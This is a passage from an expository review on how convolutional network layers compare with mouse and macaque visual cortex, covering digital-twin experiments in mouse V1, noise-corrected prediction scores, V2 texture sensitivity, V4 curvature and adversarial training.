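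"Clear" means statistically significant. These proportions do not apply to mouse V1 in general, because Walker and colleagues kept only cells that the twin predicted reasonably well, then chose those for which it most outperformed a linear model. This favours cells that a single filter describes poorly. The experiment shows that many such cells exist and that a twin can find better images for them than a Gabor formula can.

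### Twenty images for each cell

A single preferred image doesn't show which changes a cell tolerates. For a complex cell, that image would be one Gabor pattern, which wouldn't show that the cell responds just as well to other phases. For each cell, Ding, Tran and colleagues therefore synthesized 20 images that were as different from one another as possible but still excited the cell strongly (*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, 2026).

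They used the same number of photographs and fitted twins to 33,714 cells from 14 mice. On photographs left out of the training, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71, after correcting for noise in the recordings. For each cell they analysed further, the search started from 20 noisy copies of the preferred image and minimised:

*L* = average of max(0.85 − *r*ᵢ/*r*₀, 0) − λ × (smallest distance between any two images)

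Here *r*ᵢ is the predicted response to image *i*, and *r*₀ is the predicted response to the preferred image. The first term is zero once the predicted response to every image reaches 85% of *r*₀, and after that only the differences between the images matter. The second term uses the distance between the most similar pair, because the average distance could be large even if the images formed a few clusters of near-duplicates. The method comes from Cadena's 2018 work on the invariances of units in early network layers.

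Ding and colleagues first tested the method on simulated cells. They simulated the noisy responses of 60 simple and 60 complex cells to photographs, fitted twins to the cells and ran the search. It found nearly identical Gabor patterns for each simple cell, and Gabor patterns that differed in phase for each complex cell.

Real cells formed a continuous range between these extremes. A small number behaved like complex cells, and some responded to any crop of a certain texture anywhere in the receptive field. Many had a receptive field in two parts, a combination that physiologists had not described. One part responded to different crops of the same texture, while the other responded only to one fixed pattern.

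To test this description, Ding and colleagues built images directly from it:

image = *V* × *T* + *F* × *P*

*V* and *F* are masks for the variable and fixed parts, *P* is the cell's preferred image, and *T* is a random crop from a texture optimized for the cell. They derived *V* from the pixels that differed most among the 20 original images. For comparison, they also optimized textures that filled the whole receptive field.

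### What the cells did

Ding and colleagues then returned to the mice and showed them the images, recording 500 of the target cells in eight animals. Different tests used different numbers of these cells. The table gives average responses:

| Image | Response | As a share of the response to |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 varied images | 75% | the preferred image |
| Two-part images | 86% | the varied images |
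| Texture over the whole field | 31% | the varied images |
| Preferred image with random changes | 55% | the varied images |
| Photograph patches close to the preferred image | 63% | the varied images |
| Preferred image without the fixed part | 74% | the preferred image |
| Preferred image without the variable part | 33% | the preferred image |

Responses to the varied images fell somewhat short of the predicted 85%. The cells responded even less to the two controls, the random changes and the photograph patches, although both were closer to the preferred image, pixel by pixel, than the varied images were. The twin had therefore found particular changes that a cell tolerates, rather than just small changes.

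The difference between 86% and 31% is the main evidence for two parts. Both kinds of image contain a texture optimized for the cell, but only the two-part images keep the fixed pattern in place. The contents of each part also matter. Responses fell to 55% when Ding and colleagues replaced the fixed pattern with pieces of random photographs, and to 74% when they replaced the texture with one optimized for another cell.

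Using the activity of the whole recorded population, a simple classifier could tell which of two varied images the mouse was seeing, with a median accuracy of 80%. Other cells in the population therefore respond differently to the two images, so poor eyesight does not explain why one cell responds similarly to both.

Most of the cells in these tests came from the more tolerant half of the population, which could make the two-part structure look more common than it is. In five mice, the researchers chose cells at random from the 79% that were reliable and well predicted, and reported that the findings also held for those cells.

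### Frequency and boundaries in the twin

The evidence for the link to fine and coarse patterns comes only from the twin. Ding and colleagues compared the two parts of the synthesized images for 1,200 randomly chosen cells. The variable part had a higher median frequency than the fixed part in 77% of the cells and a lower one in 5%. Simulated simple and complex cells showed only marginal differences.

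They also put pieces of bird photographs into one part at a time and predicted the responses. Finer detail tended to raise the response when it was in the variable part and lower it when it was in the fixed part. The median correlations were only 0.09 and −0.14, so frequency accounts for little of a typical cell's response to natural patterns.

Boundaries had a clearer effect. Ding and colleagues searched over a million crops of bird photographs for the 100 with the highest predicted response for each cell. They then compared the bird's outline in those crops with the border between the two parts of the cell's receptive field. For 51% of the cells, the match was better than in random crops that also contained an outline, and for 5% it was worse.

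In another test, they kept the outlines but filled the birds and the backgrounds with gratings. For 99% of the cells, the best image contained a boundary between two different gratings. The two sides differed only in frequency for 39% of the cells, only in orientation for 22%, and in both for 38%. Three of the four equally large sets of images had two gratings, so a cell with no preference would have a 75% chance of its best image being one of those. The simulated cells from the standard models are a better comparison, and 83% of the simple cells and 75% of the complex cells preferred a single grating.

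Patterns that are fine for a mouse are coarse compared with the 1-degree-wide slit that excited Hubel and Wiesel's cat cell. The high-frequency gratings had one cycle every 6 to 16 degrees, and the low-frequency gratings had one every 16 to 58 degrees.

### Wiring between the cells

Ding and colleagues also used the varied images to study how tolerance arises. MICrONS, a dataset from one mouse, combines recordings of visual cells with an electron-microscope map of the connections between them. The researchers followed the fibres of 19 cells in the upper layers of V1 to 706 connections with other cells there. They compared these with 18,162 pairs of cells whose fibres passed within 5 micrometres of each other without connecting.

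Each cell received a score for how much its varied images differed, from 0 for an ideal simple cell to 1 for an ideal complex cell. In connected pairs, the receiving cell scored 0.16 higher than the sending cell on average, compared with 0.14 in the unconnected pairs. Cells with low scores also formed more connections for the same length of shared path.

Both results fit Hubel and Wiesel's proposal that tolerant cells collect signals from less tolerant ones. They come from actual connections, which Hubel and Wiesel could only infer. But the difference of 0.02 is small and depends on 19 sending cells, and the scores come from a digital twin.

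### Could the method have created the two parts?

The twin is itself a convolutional network trained on responses to ImageNet photographs, so it could be biased towards features that such networks tend to learn. As one control against this, the simulated cells went through the same fitting and search, and they came out as ordinary simple and complex cells. Ding and colleagues also repeated the search with a different network architecture and with a different way of generating images, and got very similar results.

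These controls cannot rule out a bias that appears only with more complicated cells. The recordings from the animals are stronger evidence, because a bias in the twin could not make living cells respond nearly three times as strongly to two-part images as to full textures. The preference for frequency differences lacks this support, because the researchers did not test it separately in the animals.

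Errors could also come from the recordings. If the microscope had merged the light from two neighbouring cells, one simple and one tolerant, the combined signal might look like a single cell with two parts. But electrode recordings gave similar results, and the results did not depend on how contaminated a signal was. Small eye movements could also make a cell seem tolerant of shifts, but twins trained only on trials with little eye movement produced the same structure. The two parts also did not line up consistently with the centre and surround of the receptive field.

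### How close the parallel is

The mouse cells and the high-low frequency detectors of image networks are not the same kind of detector, but Ding and colleagues write that they are closely parallel. This view is supported by the fact that their search selected only for strong responses and variety, with no term for frequency or boundaries.

In the network units, the fine and coarse groups mostly ignore orientation, so neither side seems to need one particular pattern. In the mouse cells, the fixed part does need one, and images with a variable texture in both parts worked less well. The network units therefore lack the division between fixed and variable parts that Ding and colleagues confirmed in the animals. The evidence that the mouse cells share the frequency difference that defines the network units comes only from the twin. Showing the mice the bird-shaped gratings would test this directly.

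The network family is also a small set of specialised units, making up 15 of the 256 units in mixed3a, or 6%, whereas the frequency preference in the mouse was weak and spread throughout the population, with 77% of the sampled cells having it to some degree.

There is also less evidence about the function of the mouse cells. In a 2026 press release from the University of Göttingen, Andreas Tolias, who led the mouse study, describes differences in texture and frequency as "precisely the kinds of signals needed to separate an object from its background". In InceptionV1, the frequency detectors feed into boundary detectors. Nobody has traced the output of the two-part mouse cells to later cells that use it in this way, although behavioural studies show that mice can use texture to separate a figure from its background.

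The 2020 prediction has partial support, but only in mice. Walker and colleagues suggested that a small animal might benefit from detecting complex features as early as V1, because its size limits how much computing its brain can do. If so, a monkey might have similar cells in a later area, or none. Humans often see the region with finer detail as the object, and Ding and colleagues take this as a hint that mice and humans share a strategy. However, it does not show that humans have such cells. Ding and colleagues call for a comparison with primates, whose V1 differs from the mouse's in important ways.

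## 2014 to 2026: measured comparisons between early layers and the primate visual cortex

Since 2014, most comparisons with monkeys have measured how well a whole layer of an image network predicts the responses of recorded cells. This is more general than the search for one kind of detector in mice.

### How a layer gets its score

The standard test has four steps:

1. Show an animal many images, some of them more than once, and record each cell's responses.
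2. Run the same images through a trained network and collect the activations of one layer.
3. For each cell, use some of the images to find the weighted sum of activations that best matches the responses. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. Use this weighted sum, called a linear map, to predict the responses to the remaining images.

A cell responds somewhat differently each time it sees the same image, so even a perfect model would make errors. The best result that this noise allows is the noise ceiling. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, correct for it with this score:

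score = 1 − (error − noise) / (total variance − noise)

For example, suppose that the linear map gives unit A a weight of 2 and unit B a weight of 1, and that the cell sees each of four new images twice:

| New image | Unit A | Unit B | Prediction | Recorded responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 and 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 and 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 and 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 and 9 |

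Every response is 2 away from the average for its image, so the noise variance is 2² = 4. The eight responses have a variance of 8 around their average of 5, and the predictions have an average squared error of 5. The score is therefore 1 − (5 − 4)/(8 − 4), or 75%. Without the noise correction, it would be 1 − 5/8, or 37.5%. A map that doubled unit A, added 1 and ignored unit B would predict 3, 3, 7 and 7. It would score 100%, although the cell never gave a response of 3 or 7.

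### The first large comparison

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues applied this kind of test to thousands of candidate networks. They recorded from V4 and inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last area in the brain's pathway for recognising objects, while two macaques looked at pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds. Networks that were better at categorising the objects tended to predict IT responses better.

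They then searched for a network that performed the task as well as people. The last of its four layers predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, and the third layer predicted 51.7% in V4. They had used no recordings in the search, so the match in V4 was a by-product of selecting for object recognition. A model given only the category of each object predicted almost none of the explainable variance in V4.

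Yamins and colleagues did not record from V1, whose cells they considered well described by Gabor-like edge detectors.

### Macaque V1 and the fifth layer

Cadena and colleagues tested that assumption in two awake macaques. They showed the animals 1,450 greyscale photographs and four synthetic textures made from each, 7,250 images in all. Each image appeared for 60 milliseconds, and they counted each cell's impulses between 40 and 100 milliseconds after the image appeared. They kept the 166 cells for which the image explained at least 15% of the variance in their impulse counts.

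They compared VGG-19, the network that Gatys and colleagues had used for textures, with older models of V1 and with networks that learned their filters from the recordings:

| Model | Explainable variance predicted |
|---|---|
| One filter for each cell | 16.3% |
| VGG-19, first layer | 31% |
| One-layer network trained on the recordings | 34.5% |
| Gabor filters with energy-model units | 45.6% |
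| Three-layer network trained on the recordings | 49.8% |
| VGG-19, fifth layer | 51.6% |

VGG-19's fifth layer, conv3_1, best predicted monkey V1 responses to photographs, and the score fell steadily in later layers. The Gabor model, which used three sizes, three spatial frequencies and eight orientations, had previously been the best model for this task. It reached almost nine-tenths of the fifth layer's score, so the older description captures most of what the network does, at least by this measure.

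The first layer did so badly partly because its filters are small. Cadena and colleagues scaled the images so that 35 pixels spanned one degree of the monkey's visual field. At that scale, a 3-pixel filter covers less than a tenth of a degree. A unit in conv3_1 covers 24 pixels, or 0.68 degrees, which is about the size of the recorded receptive fields. When they shrank the images, conv2_2, the layer before conv3_1, did almost as well.

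Size is not the whole explanation, because a linear map can add up many small filters to cover a larger area but cannot supply missing nonlinear steps such as rectification. In the networks trained on the recordings, the first-layer filters were already 13 pixels wide. Adding two layers of 3-pixel filters barely enlarged the receptive fields but raised the score from 34.5% to 49.8%.

The result therefore means that a V1 cell does more than one layer of filters and rectifiers can, not that V1 cells are unlike edge detectors. This is anatomically plausible, since the signal passes through the retina and the lateral geniculate body before it reaches V1. Cadena and colleagues did not test InceptionV1, but an estimate from receptive field size suggests that its best match to V1 is around conv2d2 (19 pixels) or the smallest filters of mixed3a (27 pixels), rather than conv2d0 (7 pixels).

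They found no link between the network's advantage over the Gabor model and how simple or complex a cell was, or how sharply it was tuned to orientation. Whatever the Gabor model lacks is therefore probably common to most V1 cells. One candidate is divisive normalisation, in which the activity of neighbouring cells reduces a cell's response. *Self-Attention-Based Contextual Modulation Improves Neural System Identification* (2025) offers related evidence. The study used recordings of about 600 macaque V1 cells and between 34,000 and 49,000 photographs per animal. It improved predictions of the cells' responses with self-attention, a mechanism from transformers that lets the response at one position depend on the content at other positions.

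The number of nonlinear steps needed to model V1 is less settled. Cadena and colleagues concluded that the best models need at least four. But earlier work on the black-and-white patterns that Wu and colleagues used had found no benefit from more than one convolutional layer. In 2025, *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* presented two-layer models for mouse and monkey V1. The required depth seems to depend on the images, the width of the layers, and how the model combines their outputs.

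### V2 and natural-looking textures

V2 receives most of its input from V1, and for decades physiologists struggled to find a stimulus that clearly distinguished the two areas. Gratings, angles and curves produced similar responses in both.

A team at New York University found one in 2013 using the texture model of Portilla and Simoncelli. For each of 15 texture photographs, they synthesised two kinds of image. One kind matched all the model's statistics and looked much like the original. The other was noise with the same power at every spatial frequency and orientation but random phases. They showed 15 samples of each kind to anaesthetised macaques and recorded 102 cells in V1 and 103 in V2.

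They compared the responses with a modulation index:

index = (response to texture − response to noise) / (response to texture + response to noise)

A cell that fires 30 times per second for the texture and 20 times for the noise has an index of 10/50, or 0.2, and a cell that responds equally to both has an index of 0. In V2, 63% of cells responded significantly more to the textures, compared with 15% in V1. The energy model explains the low figure in V1, because the model's average output depends only on the power at each frequency and orientation, which is the same in the noise. V2 must therefore detect combinations, such as coarse and fine edges in the same place.

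Brain scans of people showed the same difference between V1 and V2. *Inference via sparse coding in a hierarchical vision model* (2022) reports an average index of about 0.13 in human V2. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* repeated the experiment in awake animals. V2 cells were again more sensitive than V1 cells, although typical cells in both areas were much less sensitive than the animals.

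A single layer after V1 may be enough to produce V2's preference for textures over noise. *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* (2024) modelled V2 cells as weighted sums of the V1 cells that connect to them, and the model cells preferred textures to noise. Real V2 cells show the preference from the start of their response, which fits this account. It appears only late in the V1 response, which suggests that V1 receives it through feedback from V2.

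### Texture preference in network layers

Researchers can also use the same images to compute the index directly for a network unit, without a linear map. Laskar, Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2020) did this in *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* and found that the first two layers of a convolutional network qualitatively resembled V1 and V2 in their sensitivity to texture. They then developed a way to select the network units that best matched the recordings.

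Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023), in *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, compared several versions of AlexNet with the 103 V2 cells. They ranked the 15 textures by the average index each produced in the cells, did the same for each model, and calculated the rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 when they are identical. AlexNet with ordinary training on object categories reached 0.58 or less, while their own model, LCL-V2, reached 0.90.

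LCL-V2 consists of AlexNet's first two convolutional stages, but it learns without category labels. Training uses two altered versions of the same image patch, which differ slightly in position, size, contrast and noise. Each stage has its own objective:

*L* = Σ (1 − *c*ᵢᵢ)² + λ Σ *c*ᵢⱼ², where the second sum covers only pairs with *i* ≠ *j*

Here *c*ᵢⱼ is the correlation between output *i* for one version of a patch and output *j* for the other, computed over many patches. The first term favors outputs that stay the same when the patch changes slightly. The second term penalizes outputs that carry the same information as each other, much as in Barlow's efficient coding. The first stage trains on patches 48 pixels wide. The second stage trains on patches twice as wide, with stronger changes, because receptive fields in V2 are about twice as large as those in V1.

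The model predicted the cells' responses less well with a different patch size or with stronger or weaker changes. Training all layers with the strong changes typically used for object recognition made the predictions much worse. So a network can learn features closer to those of V2 from natural photographs without a recognition task, provided each layer's task suits its receptive field.

The correlation of 0.90 is based on only 15 textures, and the differences from the other two models were only just significant (p = 0.040 and 0.047). Parthasarathy and colleagues note that selecting units as Laskar and colleagues did can raise the correlation for other networks. A hand-built model of V1 predicted nearly 30% of the variance in the V2 cells' responses, so a high overall score in V2 partly measures how well a model predicts V1-like cells. LCL-V2 did better than the other models on the quarter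 of cells that the V1 model described worst, but all the models predicted these cells poorly.

### V4 and curves

Around 2000, Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor showed simple silhouettes to macaques and found that many V4 cells respond to a particular curvature at a particular place on the outline. For example, a cell might respond strongly to any shape with a sharp bulge at its upper right, whatever the rest of the outline looks like.

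Cammarata and colleagues described InceptionV1's curve units by the orientation of the curve, not by its position on an object. The V4 cells Pasupathy and Connor described are more than curve detectors because they distinguish a bulge at the top of a shape from the same bulge elsewhere. Entezari and Bair's experiment with AlexNet shows how to compare cells and units directly by giving both the same controlled stimuli.

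When whole layers are used to predict neural responses, the best layers for V4 come after the earliest ones. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* (2023) found that the first half of a network's layers predicted V4 better than the second half, and that the second half predicted IT better. The third pooling layer matched V4 best. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* (2024) found that, in most networks, the layer that best predicted V4 came after the layer that best predicted V1.

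None of these scores shows whether the predictions came from curve units, which makes it harder to tell whether V4 cells and curve units detect the same thing. Yamins and colleagues considered this a strength of their approach, because they could predict V4 responses without first naming the shapes that V4 cells prefer.

### What a linear map can hide

The score measures what information a layer makes available to a linear map, so a layer can score well even if none of its units resembles the cell. Suppose a layer has one filter for vertical edges and one for horizontal edges, neither followed by a rectifier. Their sum responds best to a diagonal edge, so a linear map could perfectly predict a cell tuned to diagonals, although the layer has no diagonal unit.

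The map can also have many adjustable weights. In Cadena and colleagues' experiment, the map from conv3_1 had 25,601 weights for each cell, far more than the 5,800 images available for fitting. With that many weights, a map can fit the noise in its training data.

Overfitting lowers the score on new images, and the effect was large. Without restrictions on the weights, conv3_1 scored 33%, well below the Gabor model. With penalties that favoured few, smoothly arranged weights, it scored 52%. About 20 of the layer's 256 units then accounted for 82% of the map's strength, and a fifth of the images was enough to reach the same score, so overfitting does not explain the result.

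The ranking still depends on the type of map. When Cadena and colleagues required each cell to use the same spatial pattern of weights for every unit, conv3_1 scored about 45%, the same as the Gabor model with its unrestricted map. The network's lead of six percentage points holds for the type of map they chose, but it is too small to settle which description of V1 is right.

### Random weights and rival models

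If a network with random weights predicts the responses of V1 cells as well as a trained one, training cannot explain the match. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* claims that untrained networks match V1 better than trained ones when tested at high resolution. The trained networks had learned from CIFAR-10, so the result is a reason for caution about training on very small photographs and about the choice of resolution. It does not prove that edge filters learned from ImageNet are irrelevant to V1.

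From the start, this research included random weights, with Yamins and colleagues drawing the filter weights of their candidate networks at random and optimising properties such as the number of layers, the size of receptive fields and the range of the weights. Architecture can therefore account for part of a network's match to the visual cortex. But performance varied widely among these candidates, so the right general architecture was not enough.

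Training also affects the order in which layers match cortical areas, but the effect depends on the task. In the 2024 V4 study, V1 and V4 matched the same layer of an untrained network, so the architecture alone did not reproduce the hierarchy. The two areas also matched the same layer in networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaw puzzles or locate vanishing points, so training on those tasks did not reproduce it either.

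Quite different models can also reach similar scores. Cadena and colleagues' three-layer network was not trained to classify objects, yet it came within two percentage points of VGG-19's score. *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* (2023) describes a model trained only to predict the next moment of a film from earlier ones. The model predicted V1 responses to films of natural scenes at least as well as networks trained to recognise images.

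This makes it hard to infer the purpose of V1 from a score. If models trained to predict the future, recognise objects or fit the cells directly all get similar results, those results don't favour any one of these tasks as what V1 evolved to do. Cadena and colleagues give a more favourable interpretation, that object recognition is a useful source of general visual features. The agreement between models also fits the earlier evidence that the statistics of photographs, which all these models learn from, favour certain filters.

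### Frequency and shape of the filters

Comparing the tuning of individual filters and cells avoids the problems of linear maps, but it requires converting between units of spatial frequency. A filter's spatial frequency is in cycles per pixel and a cell's is in cycles per degree, so whether they match depends on how many degrees of visual angle the researcher assumes the picture spans. The filters' tuning also depends on the network's design, as Zeiler and Fergus found when they changed the size and stride of AlexNet's filters.

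Dario Ringach's measurements of macaque V1 offer a comparison that does not depend on scale. He multiplied the width of a receptive field's bell curve by its spatial frequency, which measures how many stripes fit inside:

*n* = σ × *f*

The Gabor filter tabulated earlier, with σ = 4 pixels and one cycle every 8 pixels, has an *n* of 4/8, or 0.5. A blob has an *n* near 0. Doubling the size of the picture doubles σ and halves *f*, so *n* stays the same. Ringach calculated *n* both across the stripes and along them, and found that the values for V1 cells cover only part of the possible range.

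Bertoni, Citti and Sarti (2019), in *LGN-CNN*, compared learned filters with Ringach's measurements. They put a layer with a single 7 by 7 filter in front of an ordinary network, to represent the lateral geniculate body, and trained everything on small greyscale photographs. The single filter developed a round centre and an opposing surround, and the 64 filters after it became Gabor-like. Bertoni and colleagues report that the proportions of these 64 filters fit Ringach's data much better than those of filters in a network without the extra layer.

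This suggests that some differences in filter shape arise because an ordinary network has no separate stage before its edge filters. The single filter's symmetry is less informative, because the training photographs had been rotated at random and a single filter tuned to one orientation would have lost information about the others.

### Networks with a V1-like first stage

A more direct remedy is to build the first stage from what physiologists know about V1. VOneNet, introduced in 2020, uses a fixed model of V1 as its first stage and trains only the later stages. In Parthasarathy and colleagues' comparison, VOneNet and another hand-built model predicted V1 better than any version of AlexNet with learned filters.

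This appears to contradict Cadena and colleagues, whose learned network beat a Gabor model, but the two comparisons differ in several ways. The versions of AlexNet represented V1 with a single layer of 11-pixel filters, whereas VGG-19 used five layers. The recordings also came from different animals looking at different images, which were only textures and noise in the AlexNet comparison and mostly photographs and their synthetic versions in the VGG-19 comparison. Parthasarathy and colleagues suspect that AlexNet did worse because its filters were small. Both results are therefore compatible with the view that one learned layer models V1 worse than a good set of hand-built filters does, and that several learned layers model it slightly better.

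Like Alekseev and Bobe's Gabor layer, VOneNet's fixed first stage is no evidence about what training produces. It does allow a different test, which is whether such a first stage makes the rest of the network more like human vision. For networks based on AlexNet, Parthasarathy and colleagues measured how often the errors on distorted pictures matched people's errors, beyond what chance would produce:

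| Network | Agreement with people's errors |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.165 |
| Adversarial training | 0.176 |
| Fixed LCL-V2 stages, then ordinary training | 0.211 |
| One person compared with another | 0.43 |

VOneNet showed no significant improvement over ordinary training. Fixed V2-like stages improved the network, but it remained closer to an ordinary network than to a person.

### Images that look the same to only one of them

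Two images can activate a network identically and still look different to people. The −1, 0, 1 filter gives zero for both a flat grey patch and vertical stripes one pixel wide, but anyone who can make out the stripes can tell the two apart. Researchers call different images that have the same effect "metamers". If a network's metamers look obviously different to people, the network is discarding something that human vision keeps, though it might still score well on ordinary photographs.

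This problem is more serious for late layers than for early ones. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 151,000 numbers, and the output of InceptionV1's conv2d0 contains about 803,000. The first layer therefore has room to keep almost everything, although it can still lose information through rectifiers and through filters that resemble each other. These losses accumulate as the image passes through the network.

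Adversarial examples are the opposite case, in which a change that people can't see alters the network's response. This is possible even with a single filter. Suppose the 147 weights of a conv2d0 filter have an average size of 0.1. If each colour value is raised by one level where the weight is positive and lowered by one where it is negative, nobody would notice the difference on a scale of 255 levels, but the filter's sum changes by 14.7.

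Adversarial training addresses this weakness. For each training photograph, an algorithm finds a small change that misleads the network, and the network must learn to classify the altered photograph correctly. Parthasarathy and colleagues found that versions of AlexNet trained this way predicted V1 better than ordinarily trained versions did, and about as well as the first stage of LCL-V2. In V2, their predictions improved mainly for cells that a V1 model could already describe.

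Some of the mismatch between networks and early visual areas comes from ordinary training, which lets a network rely on faint patterns that people ignore. Adversarial training reduces this mismatch, but it takes much more computation and lowers accuracy on normal photographs. It also did little to improve the match for texture preference in V2, where the rank correlation stayed below 0.6.

### Larger and more accurate networks

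In 2014, networks that recognised objects better also predicted IT better, but the early areas have not followed that trend. Parthasarathy and colleagues plotted networks of many designs from Brain-Score, a public platform that scores networks against recordings. More accurate networks agreed better with human recognition behaviour (a correlation of 0.57), but they predicted V1 and V2 no better, or slightly worse. Among networks with over 70% accuracy on ImageNet, predictions of IT also got worse as accuracy rose.

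Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that a large network has many ways to reach the right category, so training at the output places few constraints on its early layers. Their results support this. In June 2024 the best model of V2 on Brain-Score was LCL-V2, which has two convolutional stages. They had chosen AlexNet partly because it was a better model of V1 than residual networks and vision transformers. However, the recordings behind this comparison of V1 and V2 came from the experiment with textures and noise, so they do not show that larger networks also fail to improve when the images are ordinary photographs.

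More recent improvements have come from changing what models learn or how their units interact. The self-attention study of 2025 added context from elsewhere in the image. In 2026, *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction as a model of the mammalian dorsal visual pathway* presented a model that predicts upcoming input and uses feedback between layers. The model reproduced the mix of simple and complex cells in macaque V1 and V2. It also reproduced the suppression of responses by surrounding stimuli, an effect that depended on the feedback. InceptionV1 has no such feedback and learned from still photographs.
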